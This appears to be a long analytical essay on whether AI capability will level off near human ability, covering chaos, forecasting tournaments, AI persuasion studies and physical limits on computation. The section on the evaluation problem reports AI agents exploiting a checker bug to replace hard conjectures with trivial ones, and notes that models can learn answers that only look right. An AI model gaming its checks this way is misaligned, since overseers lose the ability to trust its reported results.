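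The experiment shows that a smooth model can follow a month of large-scale weather if someone with hindsight chooses its starting point. This weakens the case for a strict two-week limit, but it doesn't show that the information needed to forecast further ahead is available in advance.

If the limit for useful weather forecasts is around 15 days, the room for improvement depends heavily on the human baseline. A person looking at the sky can forecast perhaps a day ahead, so the limit is far beyond unaided human ability. A weather service with satellites and supercomputers already makes useful forecasts nine or ten days ahead, which leaves less than a week to gain.

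### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits even an AI with unlimited computing power. Every measurement has some error, and quantum physics prevents anyone from removing it completely. In a chaotic system, that error eventually grows large enough to ruin the forecast. Planning depends on prediction, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems. They accept that many tasks still leave ample room to improve on human ability, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

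The argument that chaos limits prediction is sound as long as the chaos carries the smallest errors up to the scale that matters. Whether limits on prediction also limit achievement is disputed. Heninger similarly concluded that a pinball player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well. A commenter on *you can't predict a game of pinball* objects that the calculation describes a machine with nobody playing it, so it can't show how well a player could do. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that experts keep the ball where they can control it.

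Balancing a broomstick on your hand shows why control can be easier than prediction. A broomstick isn't chaotic, but small errors grow in a similar way. Suppose its tilt doubles every quarter of a second and you can judge the tilt to within 0.1 degrees. If you look once and then close your eyes, an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 1.6 degrees after one second and about 26 after two. If you keep watching and fully correct the visible tilt every quarter of a second, the remaining error doubles only once before the next correction, so the tilt stays within 0.2 degrees for as long as you continue, even though you couldn't have predicted it ten seconds ahead.

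Chaos can make a system easier to control, because small pushes have large effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that research on chaos has led to methods of controlling it as well as to limits on prediction. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send a spacecraft already in orbit on to a comet, partly by exploiting how sensitive the spacecraft's path was to small changes.

Others in the discussion reply that control lasts only while someone keeps intervening. The controller has to measure the system and act on it faster than errors grow, and can't aim a single push at a result beyond the forecast horizon. Another agent can make control harder by pushing in the opposite direction or acting at random. AI Impacts itself allows that people might be controllable even if they aren't predictable, if someone can send them a suitable signal.

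Nobody can yet steer the weather, because that would require measuring and pushing huge volumes of air. But an agent can often avoid needing a forecast, as a farmer does by irrigating. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that to rule out an AI takeover, Heninger and Johnson's side would have to show that every route to it unavoidably depends on predicting something chaotic. That is much harder than showing that one system is unpredictable. Some goals do depend on a forecast, though. Someone who has to choose a dry day for an outdoor wedding six months ahead can't do much better than consult the climate records, and neither could a superintelligence that had no influence over the weather.

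## Forecasting events and persuading people

The most specific claim that AI will level off near human ability is about subjects like elections and arguments between two people. Meteorologists can use their models to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable, but nobody has a comparable model for these subjects.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

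They don't expect AI in general to stop improving. They argue that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations, notably slowness, let machines far outperform people. In many other tasks, they think, chance leaves a large irreducible error and people are already close to that limit. But a large irreducible error doesn't imply that people are close to it. An election's outcome may depend heavily on chance while the best human forecasters still miss much of what is predictable.

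The human baseline in their forecasting prediction is trained people, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". This is a higher standard than the best individual. Elsewhere in the essay they use a higher one still, arguing that AI isn't more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with the help of AI. That version is almost impossible to refute, since a person can simply pass on the AI's answer. The version with simple tools can be tested, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance do happen.)

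### Predicting children's lives

Some of the best evidence that social outcomes are hard to predict comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children and their families by the time the child was 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-wrote, describes the competition. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the age-15 results for half of the families to train their models on.

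There were six outcomes: the child's school grades and grit, and whether the household had been evicted, had suffered material hardship, or had a main carer who had lost a job or taken job training. The organisers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives an R² of 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error by only 11%, and 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

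A simple model did almost as well using four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an age-nine measure of the outcome or something close to it. The 160 teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Noise could explain this. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child’s life*, Ian Lundberg, one of the organisers, gives the example of a parent dying after the last survey, which no method could have predicted from the family's income. Missing variables could also explain it, because the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy, and no questionnaire covers everything that matters in a family. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) followed up by interviewing 40 families at length to look for such causes.

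Alternatively, the models may have had too few cases to learn from. With about 2,100 families and six times as many variables, a model will find many coincidental patterns. The agreement between the teams doesn't show which explanation is right, because all the teams used the same data.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict, which shows that the original six weren't an unlucky choice. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. They used standard methods, with at most 50 variables in each model, so a newer kind of model might do better. This study also can't show how much of the error comes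 from noise and how much from missing information.

### Chance, missing questions and sample size

A Dutch competition came closer to separating them. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), which Kapoor co-wrote, reports how well 147 researchers could predict who would have a child within three years. The two datasets were a survey of 1,382 people and the official records of about six million.

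The organisers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best model scored 0.76 on the survey and 0.59 on the official records.

Sample size was not the main obstacle. When the researchers cut the training data for the best records-based model from four million people to about the size of the survey, its score fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. Most of the gain from more data came within the first 100,000 people.

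Missing information mattered more. The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children, and a model that used only those answers scored 0.64, which most of the survey entries failed to beat. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, because a larger share of the survey group had a child. After correcting for this, the best survey model still did at least as well as the records model, which suggests that asking people about their intentions can replace a great deal of official data.

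Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to estimate the role of chance. Even a model with complete information about everything else would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best entry scored well below this ceiling. The simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner, so the true ceiling is probably lower.

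These competitions support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that prediction from social data leaves a lot of error. They give much less support to the view that people are near the limit, because nobody asked human experts to predict the same cases. A teacher who knew one of the American children might have done better or worse than all 160 teams.

### Why good forecasters get similar scores

Forecasting tournaments do compare people with machines directly. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

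q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first part is irreducible, and only the second depends on the forecaster.

| True chance | Ideal forecaster | Forecaster 10 points too low | Always says 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On questions like those in the bottom row, a perfect forecaster beats someone who knows nothing by 0.01 on average. Over 50 such questions, the ignorant forecaster would score better almost one time in four. It would take about 380 independent questions for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out luck.

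So if AI systems and experts get nearly equal scores, either both are close to the limit or the test has too few questions to tell them apart. As with the filmed coin tosses, better information lowers the irreducible part of the score. If more research showed that half of the events given a 60% chance really had a 90% chance and the other half 30%, the ideal score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

### AI against superforecasters

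Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters are therefore far from any limit that chance imposes. It is harder to tell whether superforecasters are near it.

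The main comparison between them and AI is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. The rest are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

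When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, superforecasters were ahead of every model. They still led on both dataset and market questions in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

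"Indistinguishable" here means only that the institute's tests could not rule out that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would be unsurprising if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For the other systems it was about 0.15, so a real difference is quite possible even though the tests did not establish one.

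The human forecasts also date from 2024. The questions have changed since then, and the institute accounts for this with a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to declaring a tie with runners who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

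Some ForecastBench questions are a poor test of the claim about geopolitics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI system, criticizes the benchmark for including questions about professional chess players' ratings. Market questions are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but forecasters receive the current market price with each one. In a forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August had reliably beaten that price, so by this measure an entrant who copied it would have done as well as the best of them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

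That is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than anything in the original essay. Their baseline is a team of people with a simple tool for combining their opinions, and a market price is roughly the forecast such a team would make. But the price is becoming less of a human forecast, because AI systems now trade on these markets too.

### A tournament win and some large profits

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between people and AI bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, gives the bots' deficit against professional forecasters as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the next three quarters. The margins of error were wide, but the gap showed no sign of closing over that year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by the middle of 2027.

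On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and that people came third and fourth.

One win is weak evidence of who is better on average, because scores are close and luck decides many places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. Three AIs finishing in the top five is harder to explain by luck, and Preseen had already come third in the spring contest. At the very least, AI forecasters are now among the best entrants.

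The AI systems don't seem to have reached this level through better judgement. The same forecaster thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people, but that this matters less than the forecaster once believed, because an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In terms of the Brier example, the system does better than other forecasters by reducing error that they attribute to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed speed as irrelevant in most areas, but forecasting may be an exception.

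If AI systems can reliably make money on prediction markets, then market prices aren't at the limit of forecasting accuracy either. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake that much is at most about 1 in 55,000. But if a million customers gambled just as boldly, up to about 18 of them could do it by luck, and we would hear about those. FutureSearch, another start-up, reported an unremarkable gain of 6% on $100,000 since June. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the founders' profit claims believable, but they are the founders' own accounts, and nobody has published the full record of winners and losers.

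AI is also weaker on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think superforecasters are ahead.

AI now matches the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, though it is less secure than it was in 2025. If people were already near the limit, AI should now stop improving at about this level. If it keeps improving against new human forecasts and market prices, the prediction is wrong.

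### Persuading people in conversation

Researchers have already measured a clear AI advantage in persuasion. Two 2025 studies led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford looked at what makes a model persuasive. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* found that very large models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. A model mostly needed to be good enough to write a coherent message on the right topic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* found that size helped in conversations, but further training for persuasion and better instructions helped more. Persuasion could therefore keep improving after the gains from one of these resources leveled off.

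Unlike the two studies above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

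| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

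In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. A conversation with one of 18 professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

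### Better arguments, more information or more patience

The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

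This is good evidence that the AI's arguments were no better per word. Patience doesn't explain the AI's lead either, since the slowed AI kept conversations going longer than the debaters (6.4 turns against 4.7) and still only tied with them.

The researchers attribute the persuasive effect to the amount of information provided. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked the persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

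But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing their points better. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

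If information is the main source of the advantage, human attention will eventually limit it. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If tripling the number of claims again added the same amount, the next four points would take more than 110 claims, or nearly 6,000 words at the same density, which is more than most people can read in 14 minutes. That limit would still be above what a human writer can reach by typing.

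Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared for both the AI and the human persuaders after about four and a half months.

The experiment used text conversations between strangers who were paid volunteers. A friend or a doorstep canvasser may have advantages that a text chat removes. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters couldn't paste in paragraphs they had prepared. Since typing speed seems to have been their main handicap, debaters with prepared material might have come much closer. That is the baseline Narayanan and Kapoor specified, but this experiment didn't test it.

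### Acting against one's own interest

The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. The essay is right that the reasoning behind the persuasion prediction was wrong, but it is too early to say that the prediction itself is false.

People are not close to the limit of persuasion in text conversations, although the earlier reasoning assumed they were. World-class debaters with money at stake fell several points short of an AI, and practice barely helped them.

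The prediction, however, was about getting people to act against their self-interest. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, while giving away part of a £1 bonus costs a few pence, and people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection in 2025 to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doesn't address Hackenburg's experiments with experts because it appeared before them, in September 2025.

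Researchers can't ethically run a direct test of whether an AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings or passwords, because the losses would be real. Evidence is more likely to come from records of actual fraud, but a rise in losses could mean that AI is more convincing in each conversation, or only that criminals can now hold far more conversations at once.

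## Whether the limits lie near human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that people are close to the limit at forecasting and persuasion. A more general argument points the other way for most tasks:

1. The ceiling on a task depends on the task itself and on the laws of physics.
2. Human ability depends on evolution, the size of the skull, the energy the body can spare for the brain, and the length of a life.
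3. These two sets of causes have little to do with each other.
4. It would therefore be a coincidence if people were just below the ceiling.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to that limit. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala grants that prediction has real limits but denies that people must be near them. An earlier draft of the paper quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty grows so fast as we predict further ahead that more computing power soon stops helping. Weather forecasting fits both Lawrence's view and Sotala's, since chaos limits useful forecasts to about 15 days and a person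 looking at the sky can predict about one.

The chance that a ceiling lies near human ability depends on the range of possible ceilings. Suppose the ceiling on some task could be anywhere from the best human level to a million times higher, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that it is less than double the best human level is then log10(2)/6, or about 5%. If the range covers only a factor of ten, the chance is about 30%. Nobody knows the right range, and for many tasks "a million times better" has no clear meaning. The argument is therefore a reason to expect room above human ability in general, but we have to check it against particular kinds of task.

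### What holds the brain back

Several limits on human thinking have nothing to do with how hard number theory is. The brain runs on about 20 watts, already around a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, and a bigger head would make birth more dangerous. A scientist has perhaps 40 working years, and most of what she knows is lost when she dies. People with brains of similar size also differ enormously in mathematical ability, so at least the typical person is well below the ceiling.

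Evolution can reach physical limits, though. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But animals have needed to see in the dark for hundreds of millions of years, whereas algebra is a few thousand years old and programming less than two hundred. Evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to either. The independence argument is therefore more convincing for abstract work than for basic perception.

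In a draft paper, Sotala gives a reason to expect more overlap between people and machines. Experts learn to recognise the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do, as when a firefighter sees at once what kind of fire she is facing. Sotala calls these mental representations "in a sense an optimal solution", and expects AI systems to develop roughly similar ones. However, using as few cues as possible is optimal for someone with little time and limited attention, and a computer that can weigh 10,000 cues at once has less need to use so few. Shah and colleagues point out that many systems that have surpassed people seem to use substantially different methods from the ones people use.

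### Tasks on which people are already at the limit

Spelling tests and noughts and crosses are clear exceptions to the argument, but they can be explained without a coincidence. When a task has a perfect score that is easy enough to reach, everyone with enough ability gets the same result, whatever the causes of that ability.

People also choose and design tasks to suit human ability. Crossword setters write puzzles they want readers to finish, and engineers design bends and road signs around human reaction times. Employers design jobs that staff can do, and don't hire people for tasks nobody can do, such as forecasting the weather for a particular day next year. A list of human jobs will therefore contain far more tasks with little room to outperform people than a random list of problems would.

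Even on such tasks, the limit often applies to only one measure of performance. A cashier who always gives the right change can't become more accurate, but a machine can do the same job faster and more cheaply.

People can also be at the ceiling because nobody can do well. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call a field "high-validity" if there are stable links between what an expert can observe and what happens next. According to Sotala's draft, they concluded that medicine and firefighting have fairly high validity, while long-term political forecasts and the prices of individual shares have practically none. They based this partly on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast distant political events no better than people who simply read newspapers. If a field has no validity, a novice, an expert and a superintelligence will do equally badly.

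But experts can also fail because they never find out when they are wrong. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters performed well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn the result, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer.

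Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments suggest that the analysts had room to improve. Superforecasters with no special knowledge of most of the topics predicted more accurately than professional analysts who could read classified reports. Most of the tournament questions were about the following months, so Kahneman and Klein may still be right about the distant future. But the result shows that poor performance by trained professionals is weak evidence of a low limit.

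### Learning from human examples

The independence argument has a more serious weakness when an AI gets its ability from people. Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, so their limits may depend on ours.

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that a method can produce human-level intelligence without being extendible. His example is biological reproduction, since getting better at sex would not make people's babies more intelligent. The question is whether learning from human examples is extendible.

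A program that learns from human judgments is limited by them to some extent, but it can still become more accurate than any of the people it copies. Suppose each of three doctors gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A program that learns to give the majority's answer will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. With enough doctors, its accuracy would approach 100%. However, if the doctors all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the program will learn it too.

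Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The group imagines training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

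This thought experiment doesn't show that the limit is at human level, because no person of that time could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Physicists reached it after more than two centuries of new measurements and mathematics, so the fair comparison is between a society of scientists and a society of AIs, both with instruments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, offered a better test when he asked whether an AI could have come up with general relativity using only the information Einstein had. He said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no.

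Most scientists would fail Hassabis's test too. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. They place AI's achievements so far, including new proofs and AlphaFold's protein structures, mostly in the first two categories. An AI that never created a new way of thinking could still explore existing ones far better than people do.

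### Learning from human judgement

Developers also train models by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the ones they prefer. A model trained this way can surpass its judges, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. But once the judges can't tell which of two answers is better, the model can no longer improve by learning from their choices. It may even learn to give wrong answers that look right.

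Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving a system that is already better than people at most things, developers need a fast way to score its general ability without relying on human experts. No such method exists yet, and a flawed one can reward the wrong behaviour. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

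The evaluation problem could keep AI near human ability, because the people who check its work would set the limit. This matters least where success can be judged without relying on human opinion, as in games, formal proofs with a sound checker, and weather forecasts. The problem is most serious for work such as strategy and lawmaking, where results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

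### A human level that keeps rising

Skull size doesn't limit what people can do with computers, libraries and large organisations. When a problem matters and progress on it is easy to measure, people keep working on it until further gains aren't worth the effort. For example, they have found near-perfect travelling salesman tours and sorting methods. People with tools are close to the limit in such fields because they have spent decades working towards it.

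The independence argument therefore applies much better to an unaided person than to an institution. It still applies somewhat to institutions, because many fields lack a clear measure of success and a whole profession can settle on methods that are far from the best.

Tools also make it hard to say when AI has overtaken people. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as a system that performs no better with the help of a large group of people than it does alone. They chose a different definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet. They add that even if a system met it, people would still have to use the system to get results that people find worthwhile.

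### DeepMind's three claims

Shah and colleagues defend their "no human ceiling" assumption with three claims. The first is that AI has already overtaken the best people at some tasks. Their examples are chess, Go, shogi (a Japanese board game), predicting protein structures, and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest players in 2011. These examples show that AI can surpass people at some tasks, but not how common such tasks are, because researchers tend to start with games and other problems that have clear rules and quick feedback.

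They next claim that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should appear on more and more tasks. They contrast Deep Blue, which could only play chess, with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. That model both ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have been among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad.

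Generality doesn't by itself imply superhuman performance. If one system matched a hundred specialised ones, each slightly worse than an expert in its field, AI would be more general but no closer to expert performance. But general-purpose models have improved greatly since the paper appeared. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't built specifically for mathematics, solved all but one of the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

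Finally, Shah and colleagues claim that no principled argument shows that AI will stop improving when it matches the best people. Their main evidence, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they looked for such an argument and didn't find one. They acknowledge that one may exist.

A failed search should count for more when the search was better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a sound argument exists, and that the researchers would have found it 70% of the time. After they fail, the chance is 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. If they would have found it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. Shah and colleagues don't describe how they searched. As further support, they note that more compute has reliably brought more capability and that developers can probably keep adding it.

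Narayanan and Kapoor published a possible argument based on irreducible error the same month, but it applied only to certain tasks. Anyone making an argument about every task would have to explain why games and protein structures are exceptions.

### Physical limits in numbers

Physics does limit computation. Shah and colleagues cite the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated in 2000 that the best possible one-kilogram laptop could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, compared with roughly 10^10 for an ordinary laptop at the time. He estimated that computers can't keep doubling in power every 18 months beyond 2250. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a looser limit of about 600 years of such doubling, based on all the computation that any civilisation could ever do in our expanding universe.

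A much nearer limit applies to energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The connections between its neurons pass on about 10^15 signals a second, on a generous estimate, so this is almost seven million bits for every signal.

Computer chips are also far from this limit. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation uses enough energy to erase about 240 million bits. If an operation needs to erase only about a thousand, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient. At one doubling every two and a half years, that would take about 45 years. Engineers could in principle go further with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

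Since brains and current chips are so far from these limits, physics can't explain a plateau near human level. More ordinary obstacles will probably come first. Genewein and colleagues mention the time chips spend moving data to and from memory and to other chips, which can waste much of the computing power developers add.

Performing far more operations also doesn't always produce much better results. Jones's Hex programs reached perfect play after a few hours on one consumer graphics card, so a computer at the limits of physics could play no better. Lloyd's ideal laptop would perform about 10^50 operations a second, but with a method that takes 2^n steps for n elements, it could handle only about 135 more elements than the ordinary laptop in the same time.

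Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of theoretical limit on a superintelligence, one of which is physical. The last column of the table compares each limit with what people can do.

| Limit | Example | How close people are to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Very far: the fastest nerve signals are 2.5 million times slower |
| Real time | An experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells need | At the limit for a given experiment, often far from the best series of experiments |
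| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Usually far, since people build slowly |
| Ignorance | Measurements are never perfectly precise | Close on some forecasts and far on others |
| Complexity | Some problems need too many steps to solve exactly | Far in practice, because better approximations often exist |
| Logic | No program can solve every case of the halting problem | Equally bound, as far as anyone knows |

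Genewein and colleagues admit that we can rarely use such limits to determine whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. A negative result is useful only if it rules out even good approximate solutions, and theorists can prove such results for relatively few problems.

### Universal AI, the theoretical upper bound

Computer scientists have also described the best possible general learner. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the authors of the DeepMind report, proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by

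the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

An environment here is anything from a board game to a simulated world, together with a rule for giving rewards. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments count for more, and one with a description ten bits shorter than another's gets 1,024 times the weight.

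Hutter's AIXI agent gets the highest possible score by this measure. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and drops those that the evidence contradicts. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, so it explores when that should increase later reward. Genewein and colleagues call this theoretical limit Universal AI.

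A simpler case shows how little data such a learner would need. Suppose it has to predict a series of 0s and 1s that a 1,000-bit program produces. It gives every possible program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), in a coding scheme where the weights add up to at most 1, and predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The right program is never ruled out, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−1,000), and the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the series continues.

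No computer can run the ideal learner, because finding the shortest program that fits the data would require solving the halting problem. Practical approximations fall far short of it. For example, the output of a good cipher with a 128-bit key looks random, but a fairly short program produces it. The ideal learner would soon predict that output correctly, which no existing machine can do.

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to show that intelligence can be measured on a continuous scale with a maximum, and that the human level has no special place on that scale. This is useful but limited support for the independence argument. The measure averages over all computable environments, most of which are of no interest to people, and it doesn't show how far people are from the maximum on any ordinary task. A specialised system can also outperform AIXI on a particular set of tasks.

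### Whether data will limit self-improvement

An opposing argument comes from Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, who wanted to refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows is

effort spent on improving it / resistance to improvement

If smarter systems put in more effort and the resistance to improvement stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall notes that resistance might also rise with intelligence, as the easy improvements run out. If effort and resistance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate, without exploding or reaching a ceiling.

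Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. He finds four ways to predict better:

- **Calculate more accurately.** No calculation can be better than exact.
- **Calculate faster.** The available hardware sets the limit.
- **Start from a better prior.** By definition, the prior contains whatever the system has not learned from data, so the system has no intelligent way to improve it.
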